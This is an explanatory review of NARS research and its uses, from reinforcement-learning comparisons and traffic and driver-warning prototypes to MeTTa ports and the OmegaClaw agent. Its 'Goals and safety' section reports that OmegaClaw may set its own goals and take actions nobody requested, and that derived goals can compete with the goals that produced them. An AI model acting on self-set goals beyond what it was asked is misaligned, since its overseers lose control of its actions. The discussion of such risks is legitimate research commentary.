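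Whenever ONA proposed no action, Beikmohammadi's code chose one at random, and this extra help with exploration may have contributed to ONA's success. Each method had only one run per task, so chance could account for some of the differences.

In their conference paper *Comparing NARS and Reinforcement Learning*, Beikmohammadi and Magnússon (2023) similarly found ONA competitive in a range of environments, particularly those with uncertain outcomes. They did not build ONA, but they thank Hammer for advice and proofreading, and Hammer co-edited the conference volume, so their work is less independent than the list of authors suggests.

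A group led from Reykjavik University came closer to testing what NARS is meant to do, which is adapt to change. *Comparison of Machine Learners on an ABA Experiment Format* (Eberding, Thórisson and colleagues, 2021) used the cart-pole task, in which a program pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. Once a program had learned the task, the researchers reversed the controls, so that "left" moved the cart right, and once it had learned the reversed version, they restored the original controls. To succeed at each stage, a program had to keep the pole up for an average of 195 time steps, or 3.9 seconds, over 100 consecutive attempts.

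Eberding and colleagues compared ONA with four reinforcement learners, including a Q-learner and a double deep Q-network, which uses neural networks instead of the Q-learner's table. All five systems did much worse when the controls changed. Only ONA returned to about its original level after the controls were restored, which the researchers take as evidence that it had kept its earlier knowledge. They also report that the Q-learner and the double deep Q-network met the success criterion faster after each change than before it. This suggests that these two had also kept something useful, or at least had become better at relearning.

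The programs started on unequal terms. ONA had an extra action that applied no force. It could not work with continuous measurements, so the researchers sorted each measurement into four ranges, with boundaries close to the balance point, where small differences matter most. The Q-learner's ranges were evenly spaced, and those for the cart's speed were almost 7 meters per second wide. The researchers also tuned the reinforcement learners only lightly and did not reset their learning and exploration rates when the controls changed. They wanted to see how each program coped as it was, but not resetting the rates made relearning harder for programs whose rates had already fallen.

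ONA had five runs, while most of the others had 30. Eberding and colleagues argue that five are enough because ONA behaves deterministically, although they also describe its early exploration as semi-random. Cisco, which was using OpenNARS in its own projects, paid for part of the study. Hammer later wrote that differences in input weakened the results of the group's earlier cart-pole tests.

All of these studies used simple tasks, and most of the comparisons were with tabular Q-learning. They show that a reasoning system can learn such tasks about as well as a basic reinforcement learner, sometimes with less tuning, but leave open how ONA compares with the best reinforcement learning programs of the time, some of which could already learn games from screen images.

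### Cisco's street cameras and store shelves

Cisco, the American network equipment company, worked with the NARS developers on software for analyzing video. *A reasoning based model for anomaly detection in the Smart City domain*, by Hammer, Lofthouse and colleagues, describes a system that monitors street traffic. Cisco's neural network finds cars, bicycles and pedestrians in each frame, and a tracker follows them from frame to frame. The system divides the image into a grid and converts each object's type, position and direction into Narsese for OpenNARS.

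The program learns which parts of the image are street and which are sidewalk. The developers gave it the rules that a place where a car appears is street and a place where a pedestrian appears is sidewalk. Each sighting adds evidence, and the program chooses the label with the higher truth expectation. It can start labeling within seconds and needs no training on the particular scene. A weakness of these rules is that a pedestrian walking in the street adds evidence that the place is sidewalk.

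The developers also defined the events that the program should report. If a pedestrian is on a part of the image labeled as street, the program reports jaywalking. If the distance between a car and a pedestrian falls below a limit set by the operator, it reports a pedestrian in danger. The developers had implemented detection of only these two, but they listed several other anomalies, such as speeding and driving against traffic.

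Hammer and colleagues tested the system on Street Scene, a public set of videos from a camera mounted on a building. They write that it had "no issue" identifying the two kinds of event whenever they occurred. But they do not report how many events there were or how often the system raised false alarms, so the test demonstrates the system without measuring its accuracy. They also tested its predictions of where cars would go in a traffic simulator. The success rate soon stabilized, but its level depended on how strictly they penalized errors in position.

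A later Cisco project did measure accuracy, and NARS performed poorly on its own. In *A Metamodel and Framework for Artificial General Intelligence From Theory to Practice*, Latapie, Kilic and colleagues (2021) used a NARS to interpret images of store shelves. Other software first turned each image into a set of rectangles. The NARS then had to classify each rectangle as a shelf, a product or something else, using four general rules, such as that a rectangle horizontally aligned with a product may be a product too.

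One scene contained 152 rectangles, 107 of them products, and produced 1,478 lines of Narsese. The reasoner could not handle the volume of input and the conflicting evidence. Its accuracy averaged 46% over ten tests in four settings. A program that labeled every rectangle in the scene a product would have been 70% accurate.

Latapie and colleagues then added an attention mechanism outside the reasoner, which divided each scene into small overlapping regions, ran the reasoner on each one and combined the answers. Average accuracy rose to 95%. The rules worked well once the reasoner had only a few facts to consider at a time. But NARS is supposed to select what to process when it has too much input, and in this test it needed another program to do that.

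Latapie and colleagues also write that several years of work with systems including OpenNARS had exposed problems with real-time performance on large datasets. They developed their framework to turn proofs of concept and demonstrations into products that could operate at scale. Hammer and Lofthouse wrote in 2020 that ONA would replace OpenNARS in "future deployments", but neither they nor the Cisco researchers describe a city or store that used the software day to day.

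### TruePAL, an assistant for emergency drivers

TruePAL is a prototype that warns police officers, firefighters and paramedics about dangers while they are driving or parked at the roadside. According to Police1, a news site for police officers, the team consists of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), Temple University and the Miami-Dade Police Department. The US Department of Transportation funded the research.

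The team developed TruePAL in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. A neural network detects vehicles and traffic lights in the simulated camera images, and a tracker combines these detections with radar data to estimate distance and speed. The system converts the results into Narsese and passes them to ONA, which decides when to issue a warning.

ONA relies on background knowledge that the team wrote. *Neurosymbolic hybrid approach to driver collision warning* (Yun, Lu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example that if a car is approaching from either side, activating an alert will prevent a crash. Given the goal of not crashing, ONA activates the alert when such a car appears. Xu later criticized this kind of negative goal.

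In one test, an emergency vehicle was parked on the shoulder of a highway while another car approached from behind, weaving between lanes. The system issued a warning 2.7 seconds before the crash. Yun and colleagues also report that retraining the object-detection neural network on simulated images raised the average overlap between predicted and actual object outlines from 0.31 to 0.65. ONA had no part in that improvement.

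Hahm's *Integrating and Evaluating the TruePAL AI Assistant for First Responders* provides the best measure of the whole system. The team interviewed first responders and turned their priorities into 25 simulated driving cases. In one, the driver speeds through a red light at more than 35 miles per hour. In another, two emergency vehicles approach the same intersection. In a third, the driver passes safely through a green light and TruePAL should give no warning. The system consistently passed 21 of the 25 cases while the team was still testing and modifying it.

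Hahm was a member of the team, which designed both the cases and the knowledge needed to pass them. Neither Hahm nor Yun and colleagues compare ONA with an ordinary program containing the same if-then rules. The 21 passes therefore show that the combined system worked in the simulator, but not whether ONA's learning or handling of uncertainty helped.

ONA's warnings are easy to explain because each conclusion comes with the premises that led to it, and a translator turns these into English. TruePAL stores the explanations in case someone needs to audit a decision. The published tests did not examine whether drivers found the explanations useful.

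Hahm, writing at the end of the project's first phase, left tests in real emergency vehicles for a possible second phase. The object detector would first need retraining on real images. The Temple AGI Team still lists TruePAL among its projects but mentions no emergency service that uses it.

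## What have the students and collaborators built since, and how far has NARS influenced AGI research?

Hammer and Isaev have moved much of their work to MeTTa, the programming language of OpenCog Hyperon. Hyperon is an open-source AGI project led by Ben Goertzel, the founder of SingularityNET, where Hammer is now a researcher. Students still at Temple have been connecting NARS to large language models.

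### MeTTa-NARS

MeTTa-NARS follows ONA's design rather than the Java program's, and its README is titled *ONA-style NARS implementation in MeTTa*. MeTTa suits an inference system because its programs consist largely of rewriting rules. For example, the deduction rule is one line that matches two premises and returns the conclusion with its truth value.

In each cycle, the program takes the highest-priority event and combines it with every concept in its "attentional focus", which holds up to 100 concepts. Long-term memory holds up to 10,000. Isaev (2024), in *NARS implementation in MeTTA*, explains that MeTTA had no efficient way to keep a ranked list, so the program searches every waiting event to find the top one. The small limits keep the program responsive, but a concept outside the focus takes no part in this kind of reasoning until a new event with the same term brings it back.

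When MeTTa-NARS combines two events that are n steps apart, it keeps 1/n of the confidence. After five steps that leaves 20%, compared with 33% under ONA's method with a decay factor of 0.8. After 20 steps it leaves 5%, compared with 1% under ONA's method, so MeTTa-NARS reduces confidence less over long delays.

The program also handles failed predictions in its own way. When an event arrives, it gives negative evidence to rules that predicted something else from the same starting point. Like ONA's method, this avoids setting a deadline, but it can penalize correct rules. If a flash leads to a bang and then to smoke, the bang counts against the rule that a flash leads to smoke.

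The README lists four test files: examples of the inference rules, a chain of deductions, a Pong-like game and a planning problem. They check that the program works on small cases and do not compare it with other systems.

### NACE and NARCES

Hammer's Non-Axiomatic Causal Explorer (NACE) learns how a grid world works by acting in it. A grid world is an array of cells, each with a value such as "wall", "key" or "door". According to its README, *Non-Axiomatic Causal Explorer*, NACE builds on AIRIS, an earlier system by Berick Cook, and adds parts of NAL to handle worlds that are unpredictable, change over time or contain things that move by themselves.

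Like ONA, NACE learns rules of the form (precondition, operation) ⇒ consequence and gives each one a frequency and a confidence, but its preconditions and consequences are cell values instead of Narsese statements. One rule might be that if there is a key in the next cell and the agent picks it up, that cell becomes empty. The rule involves only part of the grid, so the agent can apply it wherever it finds a key. A Q-learner with a table entry for every arrangement of the whole grid would have to learn the same thing many times.

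NACE is also driven by curiosity, so it seeks out situations that could improve its rules. In the demonstration worlds, it learns to collect salad while a cat wanders, get through doors using keys, and play simple versions of Pong and soccer. The cat tests whether the agent can distinguish changes it caused from changes that would have happened anyway.

The README argues that this kind of learning has an advantage over computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal models, which it describes as unable to learn from correlation alone. This overstates the limitation, because Pearl and others have developed methods for inferring causal structure from observations under certain assumptions. The README is right, though, that an agent that can repeat an action and watch the result has better evidence of cause and effect than one that only observes.

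Isaev tested NACE in Minigrid, a common set of small grid-world tasks for reinforcement learning. NACE needed considerably less data than most of the state-of-the-art reinforcement learning models it was compared with, and its average reward was "respectably high". This mainly shows that NACE learns quickly, since a program can learn from fewer steps and still finish with a lower score. Minigrid also suits NACE because the world is already divided into labeled cells, while a robot with a camera would first need another program to produce such a grid.

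NARCES combines NACE with MeTTa-NARS to address a limitation of each. NACE can predict what will happen to a cell but does not represent what the cell's contents are for. MeTTa-NARS can represent background knowledge and goals in Narsese but is not built to process arrays. In the combined system, MeTTa-NARS assigns meanings to NACE's actions and cell values, so a person can supply facts and set goals at a higher level than "make this cell empty".

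Isaev demonstrated NARCES with Explorer, a robot in the Gazebo simulator that runs on ROS 2, a widely used set of robotics software. He considers NARCES ready for tests on physical robots. The Minigrid comparison tested only NACE, so it cannot show whether adding MeTTa-NARS makes an agent more capable.

### Translating English into Narsese

Language models can translate ordinary English into Narsese. The Temple AGI Team uses the name NarsGPT for both a NARS implemented with a GPT model and a GPT model that translates English for an existing NARS. Isaev and Hammer published a paper on NarsGPT in 2025. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *From Natural Language to Executable Narsese*, describe it as a way to hold conversations in English while retaining knowledge long term and reasoning with it.

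Mina Gabriel, one of Wang's current doctoral students, worked with him on a benchmark for the translation step. It contains 1,000 reasoning problems in English, of which 400 are easy (one or two steps), 300 medium (three to five) and 300 hard (six to nine). The task in each is to decide whether a claim is true, false or uncertain given some facts and rules. In one problem, Jasiah loves drawings and values creativity, and anyone who does both is artistic. The claim is that Jasiah is not innovative. The answer is "uncertain" because nothing connects these facts to being innovative.

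The problems come from an existing collection, ProverQA, which also gives them in first-order logic, the standard language of formal proofs. Gabriel and Wang wrote a compiler that turns the logic into Narsese. ONA runs the result for 20 cycles and then receives the question. The label is "true" if the answer's frequency is at least 0.50 and "false" if it is 0.05 or below. Anything else, including no answer, is labeled "uncertain".

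This procedure loses some of what distinguishes NAL from other logics. The labels ignore confidence, so a guess from very little evidence counts the same as a well-supported belief. One positive and one negative case count as "true". If ONA runs out of cycles, it gives the same label as when the facts leave the question open. The compiler also changes some meanings. It turns "A implies B or C" into "A implies B" and "A implies C", which is stronger, as Gabriel and Wang acknowledge.

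They kept a problem only if ONA's label matched the known answer. ONA therefore gets every problem right when it runs the supplied Narsese, so the benchmark can measure whether a language model writes Narsese that works, but not how well ONA reasons. Gabriel and Wang have not yet reported testing a language model this way or said how many problems they discarded. They trained Phi-2, a small language model from 2023, to choose among the three labels without writing Narsese. They call its behavior encouraging but give no accuracy figures.

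### Making a language model follow the rules of NAL

In *PCRLLM* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, the language model does the reasoning itself and a NAL program checks it. All six authors are at Temple, and the lead author is Tangrui Li, not the Xiang Li who built the emotion mechanism. The model receives a problem in English and must give the premises, rule, conclusion and truth value for each inference, along with the inputs the conclusion depends on. A NAL reasoner then works out what should follow from those premises and grades the answer.

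Each test problem requires two inferences and includes three useful premises and two irrelevant ones. Made-up names replace words like "robin" so that the model cannot rely on facts about birds from its training. The overall grade is the product of the grades for the steps, the link between them and the final answer. Within a conclusion, the two parts of the truth value are worth 25 points each and the other five items 5 points each. This is generous for a test of logic, because a conclusion about the wrong subject can get 93% of the points if everything else is right.

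Li and colleagues trained three copies of a small model, Qwen 2.5, on different inference rules, then tested each on 100 problems. They ran the experiment with models of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. At the smallest size, choosing the best of the three answers beat the best single copy. Combining the first step from one copy with the second step from another did better still, though having nine candidates instead of three should bring some improvement anyway. With the largest model, recombining steps helped less.

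The scores were low, with many settings producing valid answers to fewer than a fifth of the problems even at fairly lenient pass marks. But each copy had only 100 training examples, and these models are tiny by 2026 standards, so the results are weak evidence of how well a leading model could follow NAL. The checker can confirm that a conclusion follows from its premises but not that the premises came from the problem, a limit that a better model would not remove entirely. Li and colleagues leave it to the user to spot invented premises.

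People have trouble writing Narsese too. Brady, an independent researcher in Dublin with no Temple affiliation, argues that its notation discourages non-specialists. His DriftScript replaces the symbols with words, so that `<robin --> bird>.` becomes `(believe (inherit "robin" "bird"))`. The reasoner produced identical output for 12 sample programs written in both languages. Across 15 programs, DriftScript needed 36% fewer symbols than Narsese but 68% more characters. Brady did not test whether people found it easier to learn.

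### OmegaClaw

OmegaClaw is an open-source AI agent that runs continuously and can search the web, run commands on a computer and send messages. Goertzel writes in *Wild Times in the AGI Lab* that it began when he asked Hammer whether they could make a nicer version of OpenClaw, an existing agent, in MeTTa, and that Hammer wrote the first couple of hundred lines.

The README for ASI Alliance's *OmegaClaw-Core* mentions "a formal symbolic layer" without naming NAL. *Build Agentverse agents and connect them to OmegaClaw*, a guide from the AI company Fetch.ai, names two reasoning engines, NAL and Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN), which is Goertzel's own logic for uncertain reasoning.

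A language model from a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI runs the agent's main loop. It reads incoming messages, chooses which skill to use and can pass a question to either engine. By default, the agent continues for up to 50 turns after a message from a person. Once idle, it runs one turn every ten minutes. The agent stores information in a working memory, a long-term memory and Hyperon's AtomSpace, a database for symbolic knowledge.

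OmegaClaw reverses the roles in TruePAL, where neural networks supplied observations and ONA decided what to do. In OmegaClaw, the language model directs the work and uses NAL as one of its tools. The agent can use NAL's rules and truth values without relying on a NARS to allocate attention, the part of the NARS design that AIKR shaped most.

The "auditable proof trails" promised in the README would show how an engine got from premises to a conclusion, but the language model has to choose the premises and how to use the result. An error in either step could lead to a wrong action even if the proof is valid.

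Neither the README nor the guide reports any test of whether the engines improve the agent's decisions. Goertzel finds the project exciting and thinks it may be a step towards AGI, but stresses that it is "definitely not human-level AGI yet". In *Seeding RSI Toward ASI*, he describes a meeting the day after the July 2026 AGI conference. The team discussed starting with a group of OmegaClaw agents, measuring their performance in various ways and then improving them step by step, but had not yet made the measurements.

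### Goals and safety

The OmegaClaw README warns that the agent may set its own goals and take actions nobody requested. Wang and his collaborators had discussed both self-generated goals and safety in earlier papers. In *Goal Generation and Management in NARS* (2021), Hahm, Boyang Xu and Wang describe how a NARS derives new goals from the ones it receives. A derived goal can become a motive in its own right and compete with the goal that produced it. For example, a program that once needed a key to get indoors might go on collecting keys. In *Safe baby AGI* (2015), Jordi Bieger, Kristinn Thórisson and Wang argue that no one can prove in advance that a system which keeps learning will be safe, because its behavior depends on its experience as well as its design. They put their hopes in education because they expect any such system to start out as harmless as a baby. This approach depends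 on the system learning slowly enough for its teachers to notice and correct mistakes. The argument also applies poorly to an agent like OmegaClaw, which starts with a language model's abilities.

### Wang's logic and Goertzel's

According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, Wang joined Intelligenesis, the company that became Webmind, in 1998. Goertzel was one of its founders. NAL and PLN both include deduction, induction and abduction, and both attach two numbers to a statement, which PLN calls strength and confidence. MeTTa-NARS takes its notation for inference rules from the Hyperon version of PLN.

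They differ over background probabilities. PLN can take into account how common each category is, while NAL considers only the evidence for the statements themselves. For the deduction from A → B and B → C to A → C, the formulas are

NAL frequency: f = f₁ × f₂

PLN strength: s = s₁ × s₂ + (1 − s₁) × (p_C − p_B × s₂) / (1 − p_B)

Here p_B and p_C are the shares of all things that are B and C. The second part of the PLN formula estimates how many As are C without being B. Suppose 80% of As are B, 90% of Bs are C and 10% of all things are B. NAL gives a frequency of 0.72 whatever p_C is. PLN gives 0.74 if 20% of all things are C, and 0.83 if 60% are. If a program knows these shares, PLN uses real information. If the program has to guess them, NAL has the advantage that its conclusion doesn't depend on the guess.

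*PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence* (2024) reports that the two logics often give similar products of strength and confidence when the background probabilities are highly uncertain. In NAL, that product equals w⁺ / (w + 1), the frequency a belief would have after one more negative case.

However, similar products do not make the logics interchangeable, because beliefs with the same product, like beliefs with the same truth expectation, can change by different amounts when new evidence arrives. Two programs could therefore rank their conclusions the same way now but differently after the next observation.

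### A small circle

Wang helped create the institutions of AGI research. He was on the organizing committee of a 2006 workshop that preceded the AGI conferences, co-chaired the program of the first conference in 2008, and edited its proceedings with Goertzel and Stan Franklin. The *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* published his work in its first volume, in 2009. The conference has been held every year since 2008. The AGI Society's *The 19th Annual World Conference on Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) calls it the field's longest-running series and lists Yoshua Bengio and Richard Sutton among past speakers. Their participation shows that the conference can attract leading machine learning researchers, but it doesn't show that those researchers have adopted anything from NARS.

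Apart from Goertzel, Wang's closest intellectual exchange outside Temple has been with Thórisson at Reykjavik University. In 2019 they published a paper with Bieger and Xiang Li on cumulative learning, which means adding new knowledge to old without losing existing skills. The idea is close to Wang's view that learning never stops, and Thórisson's group has continued to work on it. Sheikhlar's doctoral thesis there, on a system meant to learn about unfamiliar things by analogy, lists non-axiomatic reasoning among its topics. *Causal Generalization via Goal-Driven Analogy* (2024), from the same circle, credits NARS with learning to change the conditions under which it acts, but criticizes it for drawing analogies from similarity alone, without regard to the goal.

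Outside computer science, Robert Johansson has used ONA in psychology to model learning. The collection *Narrow and general intelligence* (2026), from a robotics journal, includes his paper on "arbitrarily applicable relational responding", people's ability to relate things in ways that do not depend on their appearance. Someone who learns that one unfamiliar coin is worth more than another can infer, without further training, that the second is worth less. NARS is a natural candidate for modeling this ability because it derives new relations from the ones it has learned. Johansson's work is not wholly separate from the NARS project, though. *Artificial General Intelligence* (Hammer, Alirezaie and Strannegård, 2023) lists Hammer's affiliation as the psychology department at Stockholm University.

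Much of the evidence for influence involves the same few people. Of the 25 conference and workshop papers that Wang lists from 2015 to 2025, 17 appeared at the AGI conference or one of its workshops. He has also published in journals with a wider readership, including *Artificial Intelligence*, where he criticized Bayesian reasoning in 2004. At Temple University's *NARS Workshop* (2025), four of the six speakers were from Temple. Hahm's talk there addressed the need for experimenters to adjust a NARS by hand for each new problem, which is a practical obstacle for anyone else who wants to use the software. He proposed using simulated evolution to find good settings and reported that it had improved robot control in certain tasks.

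One of the two outside speakers, David Ireland of the Australian research agency CSIRO, presented a NARS written in Common Lisp. The Temple team's website lists others in Swift and Prolog and one for the Unity game engine, and Brady's DriftNARS is another. Outsiders have evidently found the design interesting enough to rebuild. There is much less evidence of people using a NARS for other work, and even NACE had only 23 stars (user bookmarks) on GitHub. OmegaClaw could bring NAL to more people than any of these programs, but most of them would encounter it as a tool that a language model may or may not use.
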